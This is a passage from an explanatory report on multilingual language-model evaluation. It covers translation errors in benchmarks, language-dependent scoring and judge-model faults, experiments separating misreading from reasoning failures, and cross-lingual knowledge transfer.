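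The two repairs overlap because a question with both faults counts as wrong until both are fixed. The overlap is tiny for GPT-5 in French but large for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bengali, where either repair alone raised the score from 90.4% to 91.6% and the two together raised it to 98.8%. A tester who tried only one repair at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much.

The old script also distorted comparisons between models, because models differ in how they write numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only 2.8 points in French from the new script, and its lead over GPT-5 in French fell from 8.4 points before the repairs to 1.6 afterwards. The open model Gemma 3 27B was affected most, rising from 45.2% to 86.4% in Bengali with the new script alone.

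Correcting the test did not remove every gap. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected test, a gap of 18.4 points, compared with 22.0 before the corrections. The corrected test can evidently still detect a real weakness.

To correct the questions, Peter and colleagues looked for translations that most strong models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated those questions again, Gemini checked that the facts were unchanged, and the models tried the new version. If they still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, where the original seemed ambiguous, reworded the English. Because this process stops when models can solve the question, it favours a small gap. If models had failed a sound translation because they handled the language poorly, the process would have replaced it with easier wording. The ten points from the new script don't depend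 on this, but some of the other 8.4 may come from simpler sentences rather than more faithful ones.

### What a translation error costs

French on MGSM was an extreme case. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader estimate. It used questions on maths, science and general knowledge that DeepL, a translation service, had translated into 20 European languages. Four language models marked errors in the translations, and eight models answered the questions. One Slovenian translation changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation, and a Danish one changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time.

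They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several conditions change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model solved the English version. C adjusts for differences between languages, datasets and models, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ measures how much a translation error matters when the other terms stay the same.

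A translation error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. All the 95% intervals for the change were below zero. The effect on a whole test is the drop multiplied by the share of translations with an error. GPT-5.2 marked an error in 63% of translations, and the drop estimated from its labels was 6.76 points, which gives a loss of about 4.3 points across the test. For questions solved in English, the same calculation gives 5.6 points.

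These are associations, so translation errors may not have caused the whole drop. Long, involved questions are harder to translate, and they may also be harder for a model to follow in Danish even when the translation is perfect. The models' marks also agreed only roughly with those of professional translators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Still, all four sets of marks led to the same conclusion.

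Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the models would have ranked without translation errors, and the order hardly changed. An imperfect translation is therefore less of a problem for choosing the best model for Danish than for measuring how far Danish lags behind English. A scoring fault is a more serious problem when comparing models, as with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in French, because it can penalise one model's habits but not another's.

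An earlier study found the same problem in Spanish. For three subjects of the MMLU exam, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024), in *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, had two experts examine the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. One translation tool had translated the painter John Constable's name as "Juan Alguacil", and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. After the experts corrected the translations, GPT-4 correctly answered between 9.5% and 63.6% of the questions it had failed, depending on the subject and the tool.

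### Translations that make a test easier

A tester who knows about these errors may use a strong language model to translate the prompts. Its translations are often more accurate than those from older machine translation systems, but the translated prompts may be too easy.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. The models answered the same questions in English, in an existing human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. Belebele is a reading-comprehension test, and XNLI asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

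| Test | English | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The gap on Belebele was 4.7 points with the human translation and 1.1 with the model's. On XNLI, the corresponding gaps were 10.0 and 4.1 points. Scores were higher on the model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was significant in 12. For Belebele in Tamil, the gap fell from 15.3 points to 6.2.

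Du and colleagues think that a model's translation stays close to the English sentence, which makes it easier for other models than text a person wrote. If they are right, model translation makes the gap look smaller than it is. But the human translations could also contain errors that the model avoided, as the MGSM translations did, and then the smaller gap would be closer to the real one. We can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy alone. Speakers of the language would have to read the questions on which the two versions gave different results. The experiment also covered only two tests and one translating model.

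Official exam translations give a milder result. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) compares official and Google Translate versions of 25 multiple-choice questions in 43 languages. The questions come from PISA, an international school assessment that checks its translations unusually thoroughly. The Claude models averaged 92.3% on the official versions and 92.8% on the machine translations, while GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% and 90.1%. The models scored at least as well on the machine translations at every reasoning setting.

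Sapenov and Savelka take this as a sign that good machine translation is often adequate for tests of reasoning. Their result makes a large loss from machine translation unlikely on questions of this kind. But equal scores don't prove that the translations are equally good, because a translation can lose detail and also become simpler, and the effects on the score may cancel out. The 107,500 model calls also used only 25 questions, and repeating a question doesn't show how machine translation would handle a different one.

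A more obvious problem is that a translation's grammar can give away the answer. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) gives an example from Winogrande, a test in which a model fills a gap with one of two nouns. In the example, people fear that wine will ruin a bed and a quilt, but one of them escapes. In an existing Ukrainian translation, the verb after the gap is neuter. The word for bed is also neuter and the word for quilt is feminine, so grammar alone gives the answer. The paper's own translation removes this clue by printing all the possible verb endings. In other sentences, the ending may fit only the wrong noun and mislead the model.

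Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated four tests with language models, and mid-sized models then scored an average of 3.4 points higher on Winogrande and 0.9 points higher on MMLU. They take the higher scores as evidence of better translation. This is plausible, since a separate judge model also preferred their MMLU translations, but a translation that gave away answers or used simpler wording would raise scores too. In Bulgarian, all four models they tested scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a professional translation of Winogrande than on the new machine translation. Machine translations are therefore not always easier, and a tester can't judge a translation by how well models score on it.

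### A missing phrase that looked like bad reasoning

A faulty question can mislead researchers about why models fail, as well as how often. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) set out to measure how often models identify an important detail in a maths problem and then drop it. Twelve models answered problems in eleven languages, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked their reasoning for this mistake.

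One problem says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots" and asks what percentage of the puppies have spots. All 702 of Ibrahim's puppies count as spotted, so the answer key gives 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions leave out "with spots", which changes the answer to 99 out of 900, or 11%. All twelve models scored 0% on the Bengali and Chinese versions of this problem and of a second problem with the same omission. The Bengali replies typically gave 11%, which is correct for the Bengali wording.

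The judge model attributed the errors to the models' reasoning. Native speakers reviewed 32 of the Bengali and Chinese answers. The judge had marked 27 of them as dropping a detail, while one group of speakers marked 4 and a second group marked 8. In one case the judge criticised a model for not treating the puppies as spotted, which makes sense only to someone who knows the English text. One speaker wrote, unprompted, that the model had counted no spots because the question did not mention any.

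Beesetty had also compared the numbers in each translation automatically. That check found a Chinese translation that counted all the flats instead of the eight vacant ones in each of five complexes, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. It could not detect the missing spots because every number was still there. It also raised false alarms over Bengali digits and Japanese fractions.

### Preparing the translations

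These cases suggest an order of work. No step is reliable alone, and each of them misses something that another may catch.

1. Check the English original before anyone translates it. Two people should solve each question without seeing the key, and the question should state the unit and any rounding. People often settle an ambiguity without noticing it, so two solvers can agree and still miss one.

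2. Translate the question and its options together. Global-MMLU, the exam on which Anthropic reports its language scores, translated them separately, and Yukhymenko and colleagues found options in the Ukrainian version that don't fit the question grammatically. A translator who sees everything can still give the answer away by making the question agree with the right option only, so every option should fit. If a model chooses among several drafts, their order can influence the choice. With five drafts of each MMLU question, the one in second place got an average rank of 2.06 and the one in fifth place 3.93, even though the researchers rotated the drafts.

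3. Fix symbols, units, names and technical terms with a glossary. Existing Ukrainian translations of MMLU turned "aquatic" into a word for "watery", and the Roman numeral in "Only I" into the pronoun "I". A glossary entry would have prevented both. For the syrup problem, the glossary would keep mg and mL and say how each language writes decimals. Anyone who converts a unit must convert the numbers and the key as well. A glossary only helps with terms that someone thought to list, and some phrases have no equivalent. Plaza and colleagues found a question about the "American multiplication table", an old expression for rapid population growth, which means nothing in Spanish. Such a question should leave the test in every language.

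4. Have a speaker who knows the subject solve the translated question before seeing the English. A reviewer with both texts side by side may read missing words into the translation. This is the most expensive step, and the MGSM errors got past professional translators. Automatic quality scores are a weak substitute. When Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, checked their translated prompts, a standard quality program gave Chinese 0.77 and Korean 0.83, but native speakers found the two equally faithful, at 4.78 and 4.76 out of 5.

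5. Translate the question back into English with a different tool and compare it with the original. This would probably have exposed the missing spots. It can also undo an error on the way back. "Alguacil" is a Spanish word for a constable, so the return trip might restore the painter's name. A second translation can introduce new errors too, so a mismatch is a reason to look at the question and not proof of a fault.

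6. Re-examine the questions that strong models fail in one language only. This directs the reviewers' time to the likeliest faults, but it needs models that are already good at the task, and it misses errors that models guess their way past, such as the wrong weekday.

The last step can also raise a score by luck. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 250 questions in either English or French, and its results in the two languages are independent. It will solve about 250 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 22.5 questions in English but fail them in French. If the tester asks those questions again in French without changing a word, the model will get about 20 right, and its French score will seem to rise by eight percentage points.

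The tester can ask the failed questions again in their old wording and count how many recover without any repair. Reviewers should also check questions that models fail only in English and a random sample of those that models solve in both languages. Hiding which group each question belongs to keeps reviewers from looking harder for faults in the French failures. After the repairs, the tester should rerun the whole test in every language, not just the failed questions.

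### Reading the answers

The scoring script needs a rule for reading numbers in each response language, because "1.125" is a little over one in English and more than a thousand in German. The language of the reply is a better guide than the language of the question, since a model may answer a German question in English. A person should check any dose that remains unclear, because the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand.

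Some testers avoid the problem by asking for plain digits with a decimal point. That makes scoring easier, but it adds an instruction that the model may follow less well in some languages. Whatever the rule, the tester can try the script on invented replies before running any model. For the syrup problem, the script should accept "11,25 ml", "11.25 mL" and "11,25 ml, en une seule prise", and reject "1,125 ml". A script that takes the last number in the reply would wrongly return 2 for "11,25 ml en 2 prises".

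Replies in the wrong language create a similar problem. The Kaggle script searches for a phrase in the language of the question, so a model that gets the sum right on a French question but writes "Answer" instead of the French phrase scores zero. Separate scores like those in MTM-Bench distinguish this failure from an arithmetic error.

The tester must also decide whether the language rule applies to the reasoning or only to the final answer. A Kazakh and Russian speaker who co-wrote the PISA study noticed that Claude sometimes worked through a Kazakh question in Russian. In one of these replies, the final answers were still in Kazakh, but a program that checks the language of the whole reply would have rejected it.

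Replies that stop early also need checking. In Beesetty's study, the judge and the native speakers disagreed in only 4 of 178 cases about whether an answer was correct, and all 4 involved cut-off text. A length limit can cut off more replies in one language than in another, as it did in Norwegian, so the tester should count the unfinished replies in each language and rerun them with a higher limit.

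### When a model marks the answers

A script can't score an explanation or a piece of advice, so many testers use a second model as a judge. If the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in another, it creates a gap between the scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in both English and French, but the judge rejects 2% of the correct English answers and 8% of the correct French ones. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the model scores 0.9 × 98% = 88.2% in English and 0.9 × 92% = 82.8% in French, a false gap of 5.4 percentage points.

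The evidence is mixed on whether judges are worse outside English. In MTM-Bench, human reviewers agreed with the meaning score less often for Chinese replies than for English ones. Yoon and colleagues found no such drop. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, chose the more helpful of two replies, and one native speaker of each language did the same task for about 100 pairs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.657 in English, 0.627 in Korean and 0.646 in Chinese. With only one speaker per language, the study could not detect small differences in the judge's quality, and its Korean and Chinese results are weak evidence about languages with much less text.

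Beesetty's comparison included Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. The judge was given the correct number, and it agreed with native speakers on whether the answer was right in 97.8% of cases. Kappa was only 0.093 on whether the model had noticed a detail and then dropped it, mainly because of the judge's instructions. When the same judge model received the speakers' instructions, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same answers. So the task and the instructions can matter more than the language, and a judge that is good at checking a number may be poor at explaining a mistake.

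One check is to translate the replies into English and have the judge score them again. Yoon and colleagues did this for 2,700 comparisons in Chinese, Korean and Thai. The average score moved from 0.587 to 0.581, and the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.78. The judge therefore scored some pairs differently, but not consistently in one direction. For particular combinations of model, language and test, the shift was as large as 0.07, which would matter to someone interested in only one combination.

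The translation can hide faults as well as reveal them. It may smooth out clumsy or ambiguous wording, and it removes any sign that the reply was in the wrong language. A large shift in score means either the judge or the translator is unreliable, but it doesn't show which. A small shift is reassuring only if the judge is good in English, because otherwise the judge may make the same mistake in both versions.

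A second judge model has a similar limitation. In Yoon and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's scores reproduced the differences between languages seen in GPT-5-mini's. In Beesetty's study, a DeepSeek model agreed more with the original judge than with either group of native speakers, so it would have seemed to confirm a faulty result. A sample marked by speakers of each language is a better test, provided it includes both answers the judge accepted and answers it rejected. The tester can then calculate how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers in each language, and see whether those error rates are large enough to explain the gap.

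## Testing whether the model understood the wording

Once the translations and the scoring are sound, any remaining gap between languages comes from the model, which may have misread the question. A tester can find out how often this happens by giving the model the correct meaning in English and counting how many errors disappear.

### Supplying the correct reading

In October 2025, Kang and colleagues ran this experiment on reasoning models. They left the question in its original language but wrote the opening lines of the model's reasoning themselves. Those lines, written in English and in the first person, presented the test's own English version of the question as the model's understanding of it. The model then continued the reasoning. They used the gain in accuracy to measure understanding failures.

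Their second change was to take the answer from the reasoning steps instead of the written reply, to catch errors in the reply. If a model works out the right number in English and then garbles it in Swahili, this change recovers the number.

These are the accuracies of Qwen3-4B on 125 school-level problems from PolyMath, a multilingual maths test, averaged over three runs:

| | Swahili | German |
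|---|---|---|
| No change (S₀) | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| English restatement (S_U) | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Answer taken from the reasoning (S_T) | 31.7% | 87.5% |
| Both changes (S_UT) | 90.1% | 89.6% |

The model's best language was English, at 96.5%, so the gap is 67.2 points for Swahili and 8.5 for German. Kang and colleagues divide it as follows:

understanding = ½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

generation = ½ × [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

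reasoning = gap − understanding − generation

Each of the first two formulas averages two gains because the gain from one change can depend on whether the other has already been made. In Swahili, the restatement adds 58.7 points on its own and 58.4 when the answer already comes from the reasoning. The average is a Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among the factors that contributed to it. Negative averages are set to zero.

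For Swahili:

understanding = ½ × (58.7 + 58.4) = 58.55

generation = ½ × (2.4 + 2.1) = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Dividing each figure by the gap gives shares of 87% for understanding, 3% for generation and 10% for reasoning.

In German, understanding accounts for 1.85 points of the 8.5-point gap and generation for none, which leaves 6.65 points, or 78%, under "reasoning". Kang and colleagues conclude that understanding failures cause most of the gap between languages, but their overall figure weights each language by the size of its gap. Swahili and Telugu carry at least 61% of the weight on these problems, so the conclusion applies mainly to languages the model understands poorly.

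On competition problems, the restatement raised accuracy in Swahili from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the best language's 53.9%. Three other wordings of the opening lines led to the same conclusion. The English questions serve as a control because their restatement only repeats the question. Accuracy on them fell from 96.5% to 95.2%, so repetition alone doesn't explain the Swahili gain.

### What "reasoning" contains

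Nobody intervened on the reasoning. The reasoning label covers whatever the two changes did not recover, which for German is about eight of 125 questions.

Translation errors may account for some of those eight. PolyMath's school-level set shares problems with MGSM, whose German version contained several errors. Where the translation is wrong, the restatement gives the model an English question that conflicts with the German one, and the model may follow the German. The reference score also makes the remaining gap look larger, because it is the best of ten scores and is likely to be slightly inflated by chance. German is 5.6 points below the 95.2% that English reached with the restatement.

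A translation error can also inflate the understanding share. If the Swahili version omits a condition and the English restatement restores it, the formula treats the recovered answer as evidence that the model misread the Swahili.

### Translation skill and accuracy

If misreading causes the errors, models should do worst in the languages they translate worst. Kang and colleagues had five models translate general text into English, and GPT-4.1 scored the translations from 0 to 100. Across ten languages, these scores correlated with accuracy on the maths problems, relative to each model's best language, at r = 0.951, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

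Even a correlation this strong doesn't show that poor reading causes the errors. Too little training text in a language could make a model bad at translating it and also at recalling facts or writing replies in it. The relationship is weaker between individual problems. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a small Qwen model 100 times on each non-English MGSM problem whose English version it almost always solved. The quality of the model's own translation correlated with its accuracy at r = 0.583, which accounts for about a third of the variation in accuracy between problems.

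Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained the model to translate each problem into English and then solve it. In Swahili, it reached 40.9% when they rewarded only correct answers and 49.0% when they also rewarded good translations. In Telugu, the extra reward added only 1.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also found that a correct answer doesn't prove that the model understood the question. In one Swahili problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The model wrote about two cages for birds and half as much space for pet birds, but still gave the correct answer, 3.

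A more direct check is to have the model restate the question in English, then have a bilingual speaker mark the restatement. For the syrup problem, a restatement without "per kilogram" would reveal the misreading. Asking for a restatement probably won't distort the result much, since the untrained model gained little from translating the problems itself, although it did much better with translations from a stronger model.

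### Translating only some questions

If a program could detect misreadings, a developer could translate only the questions that need it, an approach Kang and colleagues call selective translation. The model first works through the original question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal representation at the end of the reasoning to predict whether the model misread the question. If the classifier predicts a misreading, GPT-4.1 translates the question and the model starts again with the translation in the opening lines of its reasoning.

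| Model and test | No translation | Selective (share translated) | Everything translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 81.1% | 88.0% (19.3%) | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, science exam | 72.7% | 74.3% (20.8%) | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, school maths | 88.0% | 88.9% (16.7%) | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science exam | 75.2% | 75.1% (7.2%) | 76.8% |

The science exam is the science, maths and engineering part of MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test. Selective translation works best for Qwen3-4B on school maths, where it gives most of the benefit while translating about a fifth of the questions. It mostly selected the right questions, sending 86.4% of the Swahili ones and 1.6% of the English ones to the translator.

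It's less clear that the classifier detects misreading. Its training examples counted as understanding failures if the model failed the original question but solved it with the restatement, which can happen by chance. If the model solves a problem half the time, with or without the restatement, that problem has a one-in-four chance of being labeled an understanding failure.

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) found that on competition problems with Qwen3-8B, the classifier sent 63.5% of the English questions for translation into English. The model almost certainly didn't misread that many questions in its best language, so the classifier must be responding partly to how hard the questions are.

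They trained the model to call a translator instead, and rewarded a call only if translation had substantially helped on that question. Qwen3-4B's accuracy across four tests rose from 44.9% to 54.4% with 20.3% of the questions translated. Translating every question gave 55.4%. In Zulu, which was not among the training languages, its score on the school problems rose from 8.0% to 87.2%.

A user can't rely on a model's reply to show that the model was unsure of the wording. Kang and Kim describe a Swahili problem in which a family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times that many kittens, and another has 12. The reasoning from gpt-oss-20b included repeated doubts about what the Swahili meant, but its reply mentioned none of them. The model tripled 12 instead of 7 and gave a total of 55, when the correct total is 40.

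### Changing the question, passage and choices separately

A tester who can't write into a model's reasoning can put the English into the prompt. Mitra and Agrawal tested this in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (September 2026). They used Belebele, in which each item has a passage, a question and four choices. They selected the question, the passage, the question and passage together, the choices, or the whole item, and presented the selected part in the original language, in English, or in both. The instructions were always in English. They did the same with MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has no passages.

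They then sorted each item by which versions the model answered correctly:

| Original language | English | Both languages | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | Reasoning failure |
| wrong | either | right | Understanding fixed |
| either | right | wrong | Bilingual interference |
| right | wrong | either | English-only failure |
| right | right | right | Stable success |

In languages with less training text, more items fell under "understanding fixed" and fewer under "stable success". Translating only the question helped little on Belebele, perhaps because the model then had to match an English question to a passage in another language. Translating more of the item fixed more errors but also produced more interference.

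The category names imply causes that the answer patterns can't establish, and Mitra and Agrawal caution that the categories are not causal diagnoses. If a model guesses independently among four choices each time, it will get the original wrong and the bilingual version right on about 19% of items (¾ × ¼), all of which will count as "understanding fixed". Another 19% will count as "bilingual interference". Real answers to versions of the same item are not independent, so these percentages illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size. A tester can estimate the effect of chance by including a reworded version in the original language and counting how many items change category.

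The overall accuracy figures are easier to interpret. The numbers in brackets are the expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better. Mitra and Agrawal calculated it by grouping answers by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those differences, with more weight for larger groups.

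| Test, languages and model | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Urdu and Yoruba, Qwen3-4B | 46.0% (9.4) | 85.4% (6.5) | 81.7% (9.3) |
| Belebele, Urdu and Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% (12.4) | 44.3% (12.8) | 44.3% (14.1) |
| Belebele, middle group, Qwen3-4B | 66.3% (10.7) | 86.6% (8.6) | 79.9% (10.9) |
| Belebele, middle group, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% (14.1) | 65.2% (12.4) | 61.8% (9.8) |
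| MMLU-ProX-Lite, middle group, Qwen3-4B | 32.7% (13.8) | 34.5% (16.7) | 46.4% (21.5) |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite, middle group, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% (13.1) | 35.2% (10.4) | 31.6% (11.7) |

The middle group is Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili. English helped Qwen greatly on Belebele, but adding the original text made the result worse. Llama lost seven points in the middle group when given both languages, although its confidence became better calibrated. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, having both languages raised Qwen's accuracy by 13.7 points and its average confidence by 15.4, so it became more overconfident.

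Llama's Belebele results look suspicious. A model should score about the same on items entirely in English, whichever language the English replaces. Qwen did, scoring 87.7%, 86.6% and 85.4% for the high-resource, middle and low-resource groups, but Llama scored 81.8%, 65.2% and 44.3%. Some text may have stayed in the original language, or the replies may have failed for another reason. In the two examples Mitra and Agrawal print, every failed reply was blank or invalid, so those replies don't show whether the model understood the question.

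The samples were also small. The low-resource part of MMLU-ProX-Lite had only 92 items. The study's 95% intervals for accuracy differences on those items extend about 13 points either way, so Llama's ten-point gain from having both languages could be due to chance.

### English can also help a model remember

An English restatement can correct a misreading, but it also gives the model English names and terms, which may help it recall facts it learned from English text. On a question that needs outside knowledge, the gain from the restatement therefore doesn't separate failures to understand the question from failures to recall the facts.

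Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence for this second effect in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They asked 12 models for 2,619 facts, such as the capital of France, in 17 languages. When they added the subject's English name in brackets and left the rest of the question unchanged, recall rose in every model. It rose from 59% to 64% in Qwen3-4B, from 73% to 76% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, which learned mainly from English. Among the multilingual models, larger ones gained less.

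The English name could have helped either because the model did not recognise the name in Japanese or because it recognised the name but did not recall the fact. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) offers some support for the second explanation. It reports that factual questions in other languages activate the same internal recall steps as English ones, but less strongly.

Experiments on the language of reasoning fit this explanation too. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) compares models' reasoning in English with their reasoning in the language of the question. For Qwen3-32B, English had a much larger advantage on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, than on MGSM. The GPQA questions need more knowledge but are also harder to work through, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from recall.

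Questions that contain everything needed to answer them largely avoid this problem. They include the syrup problem, Belebele's reading questions and most school arithmetic, which may require only a fact such as the number of hours in a day. The 58.55 points for Swahili are therefore good evidence of misreading. By the same formula, understanding accounts for 20.6 points of Qwen3-4B's 24.2-point Swahili gap on the science exam, but an unknown part of that could be better recall. For science questions like these, the tester first has to supply the necessary facts in the prompt.

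Another option is to restate the question more simply in its own language. A clearer Swahili version could correct a misreading without adding English terms. This might not help if the model reads Swahili very badly, so only better answers would be informative.

### Larger models misread less

Most of these experiments used small models. Kang and colleagues' results for the Swahili school problems show how quickly the effect shrinks:

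| Model | Original question | With English restatement | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 18.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 88.8% | 10.1 |

Understanding still accounts for about 87% of the remaining Swahili gap in Qwen3-14B, but only about 55% in gpt-oss-20b.

Kang and Kim reached a similar result without an English restatement. They used GPT-5.5 to check the models' wrong answers to 1,250 school problems in ten languages for serious misunderstandings of the question. It flagged 358 of Qwen3-4B's 433 wrong answers (82.7%) and 59 of 142 from the larger gpt-oss-120b (41.5%).

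Medium-sized models still misread questions, especially in low-resource languages. Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o mini examine the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave on MGSM when it reasoned in English. GPT-4o mini attributed 77% of the errors in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. Changing the language of the reasoning may not help. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) attributes about 34% of errors on Latvian questions to poor comprehension, whether the models reasoned in English or in Latvian.

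The gap is small for the strongest current models. Claude Fable 5.2's gap in Swahili on Global-MMLU, for example, is under a point, so the formulas would be dividing up about one question out of 125, and the shares would be meaningless.

### When translating into English does not help

Translation can introduce new misunderstandings, which may cancel the gain when a model already understands the original well. When Kang and colleagues translated every school problem into English for gpt-oss-20b, its average score went from 88.0% to 87.9%. Scores rose by 7.7 points for Swahili and 4.5 for Telugu, but fell by 3.2 for Bengali and 2.7 each for Korean and Thai. The average was 90.4% with the test's own English instead of GPT-4.1's translations.

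Translation may also improve accuracy a lot and still leave a large gap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged claims using evidence known to be relevant. Machine translation into English raised its accuracy on Romanian claims from 17.9% to 50.5%, compared with 80% on English claims. The study partly attributes the remaining gap to context lost in translation, which is plausible, but the 29.5-point difference measures that loss only if the Romanian and English claims were equally hard.

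For everyday requests, the original language can work better than a translation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, had GPT-3.5 answer real ChatGPT users' requests twice, once in the original language and once in English through Google Translate, with the English replies translated back. GPT-4o scored both replies. In Chinese, the direct reply scored higher 45% of the time and the translated one 25%, with the rest tied. In Vietnamese, the translated reply scored higher 41% of the time and the direct one 17%. For Llama 2, an older model trained mainly on English, translation won in all ten languages.

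Those models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. But translating a question about the language itself into English can make it unanswerable for any model. One exam question in the same study asks for the missing words in a Swahili proverb about generosity. In the English translation, the four choices are "the outer eye", "long dragon", "Sedation" and "smallpox".

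## Testing whether the model can reach what it knows

If the syrup question named the drug but not the dose per kilogram, a model could translate the Swahili version perfectly and still not recall the 15 mg figure. If it recalls the figure when asked in English, the error in Swahili is a knowledge-access failure.

Models fail to recall stored facts even within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the rest. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, the question in one direction is where Oasis played its first gig, and in the other it is which band played its first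 gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them, where recall required success on all four questions. Recall was worse when the question differed more from the text in which the fact appeared. A change of language is probably a bigger difference than a change of wording, so a fact learned from German text may be hard to recall when the question is in Japanese.

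### Facts found in only one language

If a fact appears in both German and Japanese training text, a model that answers correctly in both languages may have learned it separately in each. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt, and the other 11 Wikipedias do not. Gemini wrote a question from each article, a program translated it into the other languages, and people checked both steps. The test has 384 questions in 12 languages, or 4,608 prompts, and the model must answer them without seeing the article.

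It produces two scores:

overall success = right in both source and target language ÷ all questions

transfer score = right in both ÷ right in the source language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%, which means it correctly answered about 64% of the questions in their source language (41.6 / 65.0). It missed about a third of those facts when the question came in another language, though some of these misses may be inconsistent answers that a second attempt would correct.

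The transfer score doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that knows ten facts can score as well as one that knows a thousand. In the Qwen 2.5 series, overall success kept rising with model size, but the transfer score rose little beyond 14 billion parameters. The largest models mainly knew more facts in the source language.

Both scores rely on Wikipedia as a guide to the training text. A fact missing from Japanese Wikipedia may still appear in Japanese news, which would make transfer look better than it is. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with 964 questions from popular articles and got similar results, including a transfer score of 67.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

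Transfer was better between languages that share a script. Gemini scored 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, although such pairs have few questions (only 16 are originally German). Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn checked the pattern on five newer models in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026). In a regression that adjusted for how well each model read the question's language, as measured by its Belebele score, a shared script still added 12 points to accuracy on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo, another test of local knowledge. Asking the question in the source language itself made no significant further difference.

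The regression adjusts for reading skill, so it is evidence of a problem beyond ordinary comprehension. But Belebele doesn't test rare names, and a Japanese name may have several plausible spellings in Latin letters. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the role of names by beginning the model's reasoning with the name in its original script. For the largest Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on questions in a different script from 26.1% to 28.6%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at 32.7%. Supplying the name closed a little over a third of the 6.6-point gap.

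### Mixing languages within a question

An earlier design made it harder for a model to rely on what it had learned separately in each language. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) presented each MMLU question and its four options each in a different language, so a model could no longer match a French question to a French answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% in English to 68.6%. They attributed the drop to a "knowledge barrier" between languages.

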